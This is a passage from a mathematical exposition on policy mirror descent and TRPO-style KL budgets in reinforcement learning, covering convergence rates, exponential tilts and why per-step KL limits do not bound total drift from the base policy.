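With p_0 = e^−200, Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the formula gives 5 × (200 + 4.6), or about 1,023 rounds. A probability of e^−200 is ordinary for one particular piece of text. A response of 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models write one at a time) has that probability if the negative log-probability per token averages half a nat.

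Suppose the rest of the base policy's probability is split evenly between two kinds of response, with rewards of 0.89 and 0.99, while the rare response has a reward of 1. The better of the two common kinds rises from 50% to 88% in the first round and to 99.8% by the third. Between rounds 10 and 950, the average reward changes by less than a millionth. The rare response's probability passes 1% around round 974 and 99% around round 1,020.

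Judging by the reward, training had converged after a handful of rounds, and for practical purposes it had. The first three rounds moved the policy about as far from π_0 as it would get for the next 900. A real run is unlikely to reach the final jump, partly because training that learns from samples would never draw a response this rare, so the limit theorem is correct here but almost irrelevant in practice.

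This example also shows that the 1/N bound can be nearly tight. At round 900 the bound is 0.0111, and the actual shortfall is 0.0100.

Real rewards usually have many levels, which spreads the policy's movement over more rounds. After N rounds, a response that is k nats rarer than another under π_0 becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by more than k·β/N. The effective coefficient β/N is thus the extra reward needed to offset each nat of rarity. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 0.01 offsets 0.2 nats after one round, 4 nats after 20 and 200 nats after 1,000.

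A rare but better response takes many rounds to become likely because the step is measured by KL divergence. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026) solves a two-action problem in which the penalty is instead half the squared distance between the probability vectors. Each round then moves a fixed amount of probability, Δ/(2β), to the better action until none is left on the other. With the same Δ and β, this takes 10 rounds, however rare the better action was. The values of β aren't really comparable across the two penalties, and the squared-distance update couldn't be computed over all possible texts. But the comparison shows how strongly a KL penalty preserves the base policy's distinction between plausible and implausible responses. Under KL, the number of rounds a rare response needs is proportional to the logarithm of its rarity, and a response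 that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

### A continuous example

With a continuous range of responses there may be no gap at all, because some responses are always only slightly worse than the best. Suppose the response is a number u, such as the torque of a motor, with reward −(u − u*)². Let π_0 be a normal distribution with mean m_0 and variance s_0². The exponential tilt of a normal distribution by a quadratic reward is again normal, and each round adds 2/β to the inverse of the variance:

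1/s_N² = 1/s_0² + 2N/β

m_N − u* = (m_0 − u*) · s_N²/s_0²

The expected shortfall is s_N² + (m_N − u*)². For m_0 = 0, s_0 = 1, u* = 3 and β = 2, the variance after N rounds is 1/(1 + N) and the mean is 3/(1 + N) away from the target. The shortfall starts at 10 and falls to 0.19 after 9 rounds, 0.0109 after 99 and about 0.0010 after 999. Most of it comes from the mean's distance from the target in the early rounds. Later, almost all of it comes from the variance, which shrinks only like 1/N, so convergence never becomes exponential.

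The exact optimum u* has zero probability under π_0, so log(1/p_0) is infinite and the original bound is useless. The version for sets still works. Applying it to an interval around u* that narrows as N grows gives a bound of order log(N)/N, which is only slightly loose.

*KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* proves the same 1/N decay for linear systems with quadratic costs, where each input also affects later states. Its policies are normal distributions centered on a linear control rule. When the latest policy is the reference, each iteration increases the inverse covariance by an amount that depends on how sharply the long-run cost curves in the input. That curvature has upper and lower limits, so the covariance after N iterations is on the order of 1/N.

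The paper's remedy is tempering, which flattens the reference policy by raising it to a power α below 1 and rescaling it. In the one-number example with α = 0.9, the inverse variance settles at 10, and the mean then closes a tenth of its remaining distance to the target in every round. The mean therefore converges exponentially, but the variance stays at 0.1, and so does the shortfall. Without tempering, the shortfall is smaller than this from round 15 onward. In the paper's general setting, tempering also makes the control rule converge exponentially but keeps the covariance above a fixed lower bound.

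### Multi-step problems

In multi-step problems, policy mirror descent tilts the action probabilities in each state by the current Q-function instead of a fixed reward:

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( Q_t(s,a)/β ) / c_t(s)

where Q_t(s,a) assumes that the learner follows π_t after taking action a in state s. Each of the N Q-functions in the final exponent therefore relies on later decisions by a policy that is about to change.

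For this reason the probability of an optimal action can fall. Suppose a player can stop and collect a reward of 0.8, or continue to a second choice between a right move worth 1 and a wrong move worth 0. The base policy picks each option half the time, and β = 1. The best plan is to continue and then make the right move. But under the base policy continuing is worth only 0.5, so the first round lowers the probability of continuing from 50% to 43%, and the second lowers it to 41%. Each round also makes the right move more likely, so continuing becomes worth more than 0.8, and its probability is back above 50% after five rounds.

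The dip is much deeper with a smaller β. At β = 0.05, the first round cuts the probability of continuing to 0.25%. With exact Q-functions, the policy recovers by the third round. But a learner that has to estimate values at the second choice from its own play would hardly ever reach that choice.

The expected reward still rises. For any β, an exact step never lowers the value of any state, meaning the expected future reward from that state on. A 1/N rate also survives. Lin Xiao proved it in 2022 for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, and Li and Wei restate it in a form that, for a KL penalty, reads

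V*(s) − V_N(s) ≤ ( β·K_0/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − γ)² ) / (N + 1)

Here V* is the best achievable value of the state, V_N is its value under π_N, and K_0 is the largest KL divergence between an optimal policy and π_0 across all states.

The proof follows the same outline as before. The divergence of an optimal policy from π_t, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits, replaces log(1/p_t) and produces the first term in the bound. The new second term accounts for improvements during the run, since each round uses values from before its own change. This term doesn't shrink with β, because even a greedy learner needs several rounds to carry information about later states back to earlier ones.

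The second term makes the bound very loose. With γ = 0.99, four equally likely actions at the start and β = 1, the first term is 139 and the second is 10,000. Values can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative for the first 100 rounds, and it guarantees a value within 1 of the optimum only after about 10,000 rounds.

The exponential phase also reappears after a delay. Let Δ now be the smallest lead, in any state, of an optimal action over the best suboptimal one. Lin and Zhang (2022) show in *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* that once all Q-values are within some A < Δ of their optimal levels, each round lowers the log-odds of a suboptimal action against an optimal one by at least (Δ − A)/β. As A goes to zero, this bound approaches the single-step rate. Li and Wei prove upper and lower limits on the remaining error that both come arbitrarily close to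 exp(−N·Δ/β), so with a constant β the method can't converge faster than that in the long run.

The guaranteed convergence is faster if β shrinks during the run. Lin and Zhang restate a second theorem of Xiao's, in which the error falls by a constant factor per round if 1/β grows by a constant factor. In the single-step problem, this happens because the effective coefficient also falls exponentially. The tradeoff is that a smaller β restrains each policy update less. At γ = 0.99, the theorem requires β to fall by at least 1% per round in the most favorable case, and the error bound then also falls by 1% per round.

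Both rates also hold for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of multi-step problems, when a policy is scored by its long-run average reward. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, prove a 1/N rate for constant β and an exponential one for shrinking β. Bounds with powers of 1/(1 − γ) become infinite without discounting, so they measure difficulty by how much more often an optimal policy visits a state than the current policy does. They assume that every policy keeps returning to every state.

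Some settings restrict the choice of β. *Mirror Descent for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2026) proves the 1/N rate for systems without randomness, but only if β, the penalty coefficient, is at least as large as a constant that describes how smooth the problem is. Adding a permanent regularization term makes convergence exponential there too, but the policy then converges to the optimum of the regularized objective instead of the reward maximizer.

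All these results assume either exact Q-functions or a limit on their error. When a neural network re-estimates the Q-function each round, the sum in the exponent averages out the errors only if they are not too similar from round to round. Davey and colleagues point out that this is doubtful in practice, because successive estimates often share a network and much of their data. In their tests on small control tasks, where they could compute the true Q-function, the averaged error still dropped below the error of the latest estimate as the rounds accumulated.

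Tied optimal actions also behave differently. Li and Wei prove that the policy converges to a single optimal policy even when there are many, and that all tied optimal actions keep positive probability. But these actions don't keep their base proportions. If stopping in the example earned a reward of 1, the same as continuing and making the right move, then at β = 1 the probability of continuing would fall from 50% to 27.6%, because its Q-value was lower in the rounds before the player had learned the right move. At β = 0.1 it would fall to 0.7%, and it approaches one third as β grows. The final policy therefore depends on β, and N rounds with coefficient β are no longer equivalent to one round with β/N.

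We also get one third by treating each complete path as a single response. The base policy stops half the time and continues to the right move a quarter of the time, so conditioning on the optimal paths gives two thirds and one third. The same distinction applies to a language model that writes one token at a time. If each round finds the best penalized policy over complete responses, all the single-step results hold, including the equivalence with β/N. If each round only tilts the next-token probabilities by the current Q-values, the results for multi-step problems apply. The two kinds of update agree only when the steps are small.

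## What happens when each step has a hard KL budget instead of a penalty

TRPO gives each step a hard budget instead of a penalty, requiring the KL divergence between consecutive policies to be at most δ. Schulman and colleagues used a budget because they found it hard to pick a penalty coefficient that worked reliably. With δ = 0.01 throughout, their method learned to control simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots. A version with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to hop or walk forward, even though they tried a range of step sizes and kept the best.

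A hard budget sounds stricter than a penalty, but it leads to the same end point, usually sooner.

### Each step is still an exponential tilt

Suppose each step maximizes J(π) subject to KL(π‖π_t) ≤ δ. As the coefficient β grows from zero to infinity, the divergence of the exponential tilt from π_t falls continuously from log(1/p_t) to zero, where p_t is again the probability of an optimal response. If δ is below log(1/p_t), exactly one coefficient β_t therefore makes the tilt spend the whole budget. Call this tilt q. For any other policy π within the budget,

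J(π) ≤ J(π) + β_t·(δ − KL(π‖π_t)) ≤ J(q) + β_t·(δ − KL(q‖π_t)) = J(q)

The first inequality holds because π is within the budget, and the second holds because q maximizes the penalized objective. So q is the best policy within the budget, and β_t is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint.

For small steps there is a simple formula for β_t. Let a = 1/β be the strength of the tilt. The derivative of KL(π_a‖π_t) in a is a·Var(r), with the variance taken under π_a. If the variance barely changes during the step, the divergence is about a²·Var(r)/2, and setting this equal to δ gives

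β_t ≈ √( Var(r) / (2δ) )

For two equally likely responses with rewards of 0 and 1, and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.12 and the exact value is 1.06. TRPO's code computes its step length from the gradient and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. For a policy with a separate adjustable score for each response, this calculation reduces to the same formula.

As the policy sharpens, the variance of the reward shrinks and β_t falls with it, so the penalty weakens when the remaining differences in reward are small. The steps also don't depend on the scale of the reward. Dividing every reward by 1,000 divides β_t by 1,000 and leaves the policies unchanged, whereas with a fixed β it would make training 1,000 times slower.

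Every step still tilts the policy by the same reward, so the policies lie on the same path as before, and the effective coefficient is still 1/(1/β_1 + … + 1/β_N). The budget determines only how far along the path each step goes. Neu and colleagues say in a footnote that TRPO's constrained update differs from the penalized one only in the learning rate. This is exact for KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t), the order in which they write the update, but only approximate for the reverse order, which TRPO uses.

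### The greedy policy arrives after finitely many steps

With a constant penalty coefficient, the policy approaches a greedy one without ever reaching it. With a hard budget, it gets there. The proof below does not come from a published paper. It applies the identity for log(p_{t+1}/p_t) to a step that spends its whole budget:

log(p_{t+1}/p_t) = (r* − J(π_{t+1}))/β_t + δ ≥ δ

Each such step multiplies the probability of an optimal response by at least e^δ. Once p_t is at least e^−δ, the base policy conditioned on the optimal responses is at most log(1/p_t) ≤ δ away, so the next step can jump straight to it. The number of steps is therefore at most

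⌈ log(1/p_0)/δ ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For p_0 = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, this gives 70 steps.

*The Ball-Proximal (="Broximal") Point Method* (Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for minimizing convex functions with ordinary distances. Each step moves to the lowest point within a ball of radius t around the current point. A step that doesn't reach a minimizer reduces the squared distance to it by at least t², so the number of steps is at most the initial squared distance divided by t², rounded up. The KL bound above has the same form, with log(1/p_0) in place of the initial squared distance and δ in place of t². The paper also extends the method to Bregman divergences, a family that includes KL divergence.

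The bound of 70 is very loose because it ignores the shortfall term. With only two reward levels, the exact calculation for p_0 = 0.001 and δ = 0.1 gives seven steps. If we write p = sin²θ, a small step raises θ by about √(δ/2). Since θ can't exceed π/2 (where π is the number, not a policy), about π/√(2δ) steps are enough, however rare the optimal response was at the start. That is about 7 steps at δ = 0.1 and 22 at δ = 0.01.

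In the four-response example with the overrated bad text, with δ = 0.1, average true quality peaks at about 0.75 after the third step, and the policy produces only the bad text from the tenth step on. With a penalty of β = 0.5, the bad text had reached only 91% after 20 rounds. The coefficient β_t drops from 0.35 at the first step to 0.17 at the fourth, then rises to 0.22 at the seventh, when the policy is split between the good answer and the bad text and the variance is higher again.

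A hard KL budget differs most from a penalty when the best response starts with a very low probability. In the earlier example, a response with probability e^−200 and a reward advantage of 0.01 needed about 1,020 rounds at β = 0.05 to reach 99%. With exact steps at δ = 0.1, it reaches 100% in 11 steps. The first three steps remove almost all of the worst responses. The fourth can then use nearly its whole budget on the rare response, raising it from practically zero to 0.05%. This increase stays within the budget because KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) weights each log-ratio by the new probability, and 0.05% of 191 nats is about 0.1 nats. The equivalent penalty coefficient for that step is about 0.00005.

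A real run would never sample the rare response, but the same mechanism applies to reward differences among the responses it does sample. If correct answers differ in reward only because of a tiny length penalty or a quirk of the reward model, each step under a hard budget still moves the policy by a KL of δ to exploit that difference. With a fixed β, the difference would have little effect for many rounds.

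In multi-step problems, reaching zero probability exactly can also leave the policy stuck on a worse action. Suppose the player who can stop for 0.8 or continue to a choice between a right move worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0 starts with even odds at both choices. If each choice has a budget of 0.7 nats, just above log 2, the first step makes both choices greedy. The player then always stops, because continuing was worth only 0.5 under the base policy. Continuing is now worth 1, but its probability is zero and no finite budget can restore it. With a penalty, or with a budget of 0.1, the player recovers.

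### Reversing the order of the KL divergence

TRPO's practical algorithm limits KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}), with the old policy first. This divergence is infinite when the new policy is greedy and the old one still gives some probability to a worse response. No finite budget allows that step, so the policy approaches the greedy one but never reaches it.

With two responses, rewards of 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, the next value p' solves

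0.5·log(0.5/p') + 0.5·log(0.5/(1 − p')) = 0.1

which gives p' = 0.713. The table continues this sequence and compares it with the other order. The column for β_t belongs to the runs with the new policy first and shows the coefficient for the step that led to that row.

| Step | New policy first: right answer | β_t | Old policy first: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 50% |
| 1 | 72.0% | 1.06 | 71.3% |
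| 2 | 90.2% | 0.79 | 88.0% |
| 3 | 99.94% | 0.19 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 99.98% |
| 5 | 100% | – | all but about 10^−279 |

Never reaching the limit is therefore weak protection. Once the remaining probability m of a wrong answer is small, a step constrained by KL(π_old‖π_new) multiplies it by roughly e^−(1 + δ/m), because the KL weights the log-ratio for wrong answers by only m. As m gets smaller, each step shrinks it by a larger factor.

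Hsu and colleagues point out that the two orders are nearly equal at the start because they have the same second-order approximation. On common benchmark tasks, they found that the two divergences had a correlation close to 1 throughout training. The difference matters when the probability of individual responses changes a lot.

With more than two reward levels, the exact step in TRPO's order is not an exponential tilt. The Lagrange condition gives

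π_{t+1}(y) = λ·π_t(y) / (μ − r(y))

where μ is a constant above the highest reward, and λ and μ together make the probabilities sum to one and spend the budget. This form favors the top response much more strongly when μ is only slightly above r*. In the first step of the four-response example at δ = 0.1, the bad text goes from 0.1% to 1.6%, compared with 0.3% for the exponential tilt, although the average reward is almost the same.

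*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He et al., 2019) gives an equation for how far a single action's probability can move under this budget. The limit depends only on δ and the old probability, not on the number of other actions. At δ = 0.1, a response with a probability of 0.1% can rise to 10% in one step, and one with a probability of one in a million can rise to 9.5%. With the new policy first in the KL, the limits are 3.7% and 1.2%. PPO's clipping is far more restrictive for rare responses. With a 20% clip, the incentive to raise a response from 0.1% stops at 0.12%. Wang and colleagues see this as a defect because a clipped policy can lose a good action that it rarely tries. They widen the clipping range for rare actions to match the KL budget.

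When the old policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, a single step can give up to 1 − e^−δ of the probability, or 9.5% at δ = 0.1, to a response that the old policy never produced. The base policy no longer determines which responses are possible, though the learner still has to find such a response before it can be rewarded.

### What the budget does guarantee

TRPO's lower bound ensures that a step with the full theoretical penalty can't make the policy worse. To prove it, suppose that in every state the old and new policies can be paired so that they choose different actions with probability at most α. The learner's estimate of the new policy's reward correctly accounts for the first disagreement along a trajectory. Its error comes only from trajectories with two or more disagreements, so the error is at most proportional to α². Since α² is at most the largest KL divergence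 in any state, a penalty on that divergence with a large enough coefficient is at least as large as the error.

A step that maximizes the estimate within a fixed budget has a weaker guarantee, because the estimated gain may be smaller than the possible error.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) shows that such a step can lower the total discounted reward by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage over the old one. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. TRPO also checks each step and shortens it until the estimate improves and the KL budget holds. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the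 policy.

These results compare π_{t+1} with π_t. They don't involve the base policy or any limit on how high the reward should go. *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) uses "trust region" in this sense, classifying mirror descent as a trust-region method because its successive iterates are close to one another.

In *Non-Euclidean Broximal Point Method* (2025), Gruntkowska and Richtárik explain when and why a step's radius must be limited. If the learner could optimize the true objective exactly, a large enough radius would let it reach the optimum in one step. The radius has to be limited only when the learner optimizes an approximation built at the current point, such as a linear one, because the approximation becomes inaccurate farther away. A well-chosen budget therefore makes training more likely to reach the reward maximizer.

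The budget may also fail to limit divergence on individual prompts or states. Schulman and colleagues wanted to limit the divergence in every state, but this created too many constraints, so they limited the average and called it a heuristic approximation. They could compare the two only on a simple pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower with the per-state limit. They concluded that the two had similar effects.

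An averaged budget has a single β_t for all prompts, and prompts on which every response earns the same reward use none of it. Suppose a batch has 100 prompts, the policy already answers 99 of them perfectly, and δ = 0.01. The last prompt can then use the whole batch's budget of 1 nat. If its right answer has a probability of 37%, one step can raise that to 100% when the new policy is the first argument of the KL. A budget of 0.01 for each prompt would spread the same change over about 13 steps. The finite-step bound still holds if log(1/p_0) is replaced by its average over prompts, so averaging changes which prompts move first, but the policy still becomes greedy on all of them.

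## Why KL budgets per step do not bound the total drift

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the divergence between A and C can exceed the sum of the divergences between A and B and between B and C. If KL obeyed the inequality, a policy that took N steps with budget δ would end at most Nδ from the base policy. With TRPO's δ = 0.01, the total drift KL(π_N‖π_0) after 100 steps would be at most 1 nat.

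KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the total drift after N steps can be much larger than Nδ. In the previous section, a response with a base probability of e^−200 reached 100% in 11 steps with δ = 0.1. Those steps add up to at most 1.1 nats, but the final policy is 200 nats from π_0.

### The term missing from the sum

To see where the rest comes from, take three policies π_0, π_1 and π_2 and split the logarithm in the total:

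KL(π_2‖π_0) = Σ_y π_2(y)·log(π_2(y)/π_1(y)) + Σ_y π_2(y)·log(π_1(y)/π_0(y))

The first sum is KL(π_2‖π_1). The second would be KL(π_1‖π_0) if it averaged under π_1, but it averages under π_2. Correcting for the difference gives the three-point identity:

KL(π_2‖π_0) = KL(π_2‖π_1) + KL(π_1‖π_0) + Σ_y (π_2(y) − π_1(y))·log(π_1(y)/π_0(y))

The last sum, the cross term, is the change in the average of log(π_1/π_0) when the policy moves from π_1 to π_2. If the second step adds probability to the same responses as the first, the cross term is positive and the total KL exceeds the sum of the per-step KLs.

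Exact rounds with a fixed reward always do this. On that path log(π_t/π_0) is t·r/β minus a constant, so the cross term for the next round is

(t/β) · (J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t))

Exact rounds never lower the reward, so this term is never negative, and the total drift is at least the sum of the steps. The same holds for steps with a hard budget, with the reciprocal of the effective coefficient so far in place of t/β. A given gain in reward therefore adds more drift later in a run.

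The opening two-answer example, with β = 1 and a base policy that is right 20% of the time, gives these numbers in nats:

| Round | Right answers | KL of the step | Cross term | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.109 | – | 0.109 |
| 2 | 64.9% | 0.121 | 0.244 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 83.4% | 0.085 | 0.370 | 0.930 |

The three steps add up to only 0.315 nats. Cross terms make up the other two thirds of the drift.

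A later step can also reverse an earlier one. If the second step returned the policy from 40.5% to 20%, the KLs of the two steps would add up to 0.205 nats, the cross term would be −0.205 and the total drift would be zero. Something similar happens when developers correct a faulty reward and later rounds undo earlier ones. We can't use the sum of the per-step KLs as an upper or lower bound on the drift without knowing the direction of the steps.

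In some algorithms, the geometry determines the sign of the cross term. One approach to safe reinforcement learning first takes a reward-increasing step within the budget, then moves to the closest policy in KL that satisfies a safety constraint. If the permitted policies form a convex set that contains the current policy, the divergence between the current and uncorrected policies is at least the divergence between the current and corrected policies plus that between the corrected and uncorrected policies. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) use this Pythagorean inequality to argue that the correction keeps the policy within its budget. Both also have to swap the arguments of the KL divergence, which they justify by its near symmetry for small steps.

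### Why small steps in one direction grow as N²

Suppose a policy picks a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each step moves the mean by ε in the same direction. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means. Each step therefore costs ε²/2, and the total drift after N steps is

(Nε)²/2 = N² · ε²/2

This total drift is N² times the KL of one step and N times the sum of the per-step KLs. With δ = 0.01, the mean moves by about 0.14 standard deviations per step. After 100 steps, it is 14 standard deviations from where it started and the total drift is 100 nats. The individual steps account for 1 nat of that total and the cross terms for the other 99.

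KL-regularized reward maximization also produces exactly this path when the reward is the number itself. Each step's exponential tilt shifts the mean by 1/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The reward has no maximum, so the drift grows without limit.

The square appears in other smooth families of policies because KL divergence has its minimum, zero, where the two policies agree. A smooth function has no linear term at its minimum, so for a small change Δ in a parameter,

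KL ≈ F·Δ²/2

where F is the Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to the parameter. (With many parameters, F is a matrix and F·Δ² becomes ΔᵀFΔ.) Doubling a small change quadruples the divergence. As in the previous section, the order of the arguments hardly matters at this scale.

The square root √(ΔᵀFΔ), which we can call the Fisher length of the step, behaves like a distance. A step with a small KL divergence δ has a Fisher length of about √(2δ). If N such steps point the same way, their lengths add up to N√(2δ), and the total drift, which is half the square of that length, is N²δ. If every step is at right angles to the others, the combined length is only √N·√(2δ) and the drift is Nδ. Adding up the per-step KL divergences is therefore about right for a policy that wanders at random, but reward maximization with a fixed reward keeps pushing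 in one direction, so the sum underestimates the drift.

For exponential tilts, the parameter is 1/β and the Fisher information is the variance of the reward. Take two equally likely responses with rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 10. Over ten rounds, the per-step KL divergences add up to 0.0115 nats, while the total drift is 0.111 nats. The ratio is 9.6 instead of 10 because the variance falls slightly as the policy sharpens. The N² law is an approximation that requires the Fisher information to stay roughly constant.

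*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the same relation to study how reinforcement learning changes the weights of language models. The paper proves that a sufficiently small update with a KL divergence of at most K has a Fisher length of at most about √(2K). If the Fisher information is at least μ in every direction the update uses, the weights move by at most about √(2K/μ). Both bounds apply to a single update. If N updates all satisfied the second bound with the same μ, the bound on their total movement would be N times as large.

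### A rare response can make the total as large as you like

The N² law is not the worst case. Consider one response whose probability rises in two steps:

- π_0 gives it 0.001·e^−100
- π_1 gives it 0.001
- π_2 gives it 0.03

Suppose two steps raise the probability of a rare response from 0.001·e^(−100) to 0.001 and then to 0.03, while the other responses share the remaining probability in constant proportions. The first step's KL divergence from the previous policy is 0.001·100 nats for the rare response, minus about 0.001 for the others, or 0.099. The second step's is 0.03·log 30 minus about 0.029, or 0.073. Both fit within a budget of 0.1 nats. But the total drift, the KL divergence of the final policy from the initial one, is about 0.03·103.4 minus 0.03, or 3.07 nats, almost 18 times the sum of the two steps' divergences.

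As in the e^−200 example, the first step has a small KL because the log-ratio of 100 is weighted by the response's new probability, which is only 0.001. The second step's KL is measured from π_1, under which the response is uncommon but no longer extremely rare. Relative to π_0, though, the probability added in the second step is multiplied by the full log-ratio of 100, so the cross term is (0.03 − 0.001)·100, or 2.9 nats.

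More extreme probabilities make the gap larger. If the probability goes from 10^−5·e^−10,000 to 10^−5 and then to 0.012, the KL divergences of the two steps are still about 0.10 and 0.07 nats, but the total drift is 120 nats. The total drift has no upper limit, so no formula that uses only the step sizes can bound it for arbitrary policies.

Putting the old policy first in the KL divergence doesn't remove the problem. If the first example runs backward, a response falls from 3% to 0.1% and then to practically zero. The KLs of the two steps are again 0.073 and 0.099 nats, and the total KL(π_0‖π_2) is again 3.07. Whether the two directions of KL are nearly equal depends on the kind of policy. In the example's original order, KL(π_1‖π_0) is 0.099, but KL(π_0‖π_1) is only 0.001.

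Probabilities like these are ordinary for long texts, but the first step is less realistic, because a learner that trains on its own samples will not draw such a text. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. Their result is for a method that trains a model on preferences between its own responses, in rounds that approximate mirror descent. They construct a problem on which the method stays a constant distance from the solution unless the number of samples grows exponentially in 1/β, where β is the weight of a penalty toward a fixed reference. At β = 0.01, the method stays that far from the solution with 99% probability in runs of up to about 180 million samples.

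That makes sampling a stronger barrier to very rare responses than the KL budget. The barrier is incomplete, because training a neural network on similar texts can make a response more likely even if it is never sampled. Sampling also offers little protection against moderately rare responses, since one with a base probability of one in a million may well be sampled during a long run.

### The ceiling that the base policy sets

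On the exact reward path over finitely many responses, the total drift does have an upper limit. The identity from the section on convergence speed gives

KL(π_N‖π_0) = log(p_N/p_0) − N·(r* − J(π_N))/β ≤ log(1/p_0)

where p_N is again the probability of an optimal response after N rounds. The drift approaches log(1/p_0) as the policy becomes greedy. With hard budgets it reaches this value after finitely many steps.

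Neither δ nor β appears in the limit. Suppose the reward has only two levels and the better responses start at a combined probability of 0.001. Exact steps then reach the greedy policy as follows:

| Budget δ | Steps needed | Sum of the budgets | Final total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | about 22 | about 0.22 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | about 220 | about 0.022 | 6.9 |

Reducing the per-step KL budget δ makes the sum of the per-step KLs smaller but leaves the final drift unchanged. The number of steps needed grows only like 1/√δ, so the sum shrinks like √δ. With small enough steps, a developer could move a policy from π_0 to the greedy policy while the per-step KLs add up to a thousandth of a nat.

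The ceiling is reassuring only for some prompts. If the base policy gives an optimal response 20% of the time, even a greedy policy can be only 1.6 nats away. If the highest-reward response is a single text with a base probability of e^−200, the ceiling is 200 nats. Over many prompts, the ceiling is the average of log(1/p_0), where p_0 is the base policy's probability of giving an optimal response.

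The ceiling also assumes a fixed reward. If the reward changes during the run, the policy may leave the path, and the only general ceiling for a finite set of responses is then the logarithm of 1 over the smallest base probability. For long texts, this can be thousands of nats. With continuous responses there may be no ceiling, as in the earlier example of a normal distribution with a linear reward.

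### Relaxed triangle inequalities for Gaussians

Restricting the policies to one family can rule out the rare-response problem. Policies in robotics are often Gaussian, so their tails have a fixed shape, and for Gaussians the KL divergences of two successive steps do bound the total drift.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, proved the first such bound. If KL(π_2‖π_1) is at most δ_1 and KL(π_1‖π_0) is at most δ_2, and both are small, then KL(π_2‖π_0) is less than approximately

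3δ_1 + 3δ_2 + 2√(δ_1·δ_2)

in any number of dimensions. The three-point identity is exact but requires knowledge of the policies, whereas this inequality uses only the sizes of the steps.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the exact maximum. Let w(δ) be the larger solution of x − log x = 1 + 2δ. The largest possible total is

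(w(δ_1) − 1)·(w(δ_2) − 1)/2 + δ_1 + δ_2

For small steps this is close to δ_1 + δ_2 + 2√(δ_1·δ_2), or (√δ_1 + √δ_2)². Two equal small steps can therefore add up to about four times one step, which is the N² law for N = 2. The multiple grows with step size. Two steps of 0.1 nats can give a total of 0.498 nats, and two steps of 1 nat can give 8.14 nats.

Shifting the mean twice by a step of 1 nat gives a total of 4 nats. To reach 8.14 nats, the mean has to stay fixed while the variance along one direction grows by a factor of 4.5 in each step. The total is this large because a wide distribution often produces values that were almost impossible under a narrow one. Reward maximization more often narrows a policy, and two narrowing steps of 1 nat each give a total of 2.45 nats, not much more than their sum of 2 nats.

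Over more than two steps, the drift in the widening case can grow much faster than N². With δ = 0.01, each step can multiply the variance by 1.21. The total drift is then 2.0 nats after 10 steps and more than 100 million nats after 100, compared with 1 and 100 under the N² law. Exact budgeted steps would produce this sequence if the reward were the square of the chosen number, because extreme values in both directions would score best. So even for Gaussians, a bound for two steps doesn't imply a bound of N²δ for a long run.

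*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses such an inequality for a guarantee over two steps. Each iteration of its algorithm first searches within a KL radius D of the current policy for the best action distribution that meets a safety limit. It then trains the policy network toward that distribution, with a budget δ on the network's own change. If δ is smaller than D, even the worst possible network update leaves the last safe policy within the next search radius, so the algorithm can recover.

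Two bad updates in a row could move the network farther than 2δ. The paper uses the 2021 inequality to show that δ < D/8 is enough for Gaussian policies when the steps are small. Xiao and colleagues' result raises this limit to about D/4. The paper finds that for longer sequences of bad updates, δ must shrink faster than the number of updates grows, which slows training. It suggests that protection against one or two bad updates should be enough in practice.

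That is a sensible goal for recovering from an occasional bad update, but it is very different from staying near π_0 for a whole run. Even under the N² law, keeping total drift below 10 nats over 1,000 steps would require δ = 0.00001, a thousandth of TRPO's setting.

### Measures that do add up

Some other measures of difference obey the triangle inequality for all policies. The total variation distance is half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)|, which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality connects it to KL divergence:

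TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* uses this inequality to limit the effect of a single update. Over N steps, each with budget δ, the inequality bounds the total variation distance by N·√(δ/2). At δ = 0.01, each step contributes at most 0.071, so the bound exceeds 1 after 15 steps. Total variation can never exceed 1, so from then on the bound places no limit on the drift.

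The Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ_y √(P(y)·Q(y))), has the same limitation. It also obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1, and a step with budget δ can again contribute up to √(δ/2).

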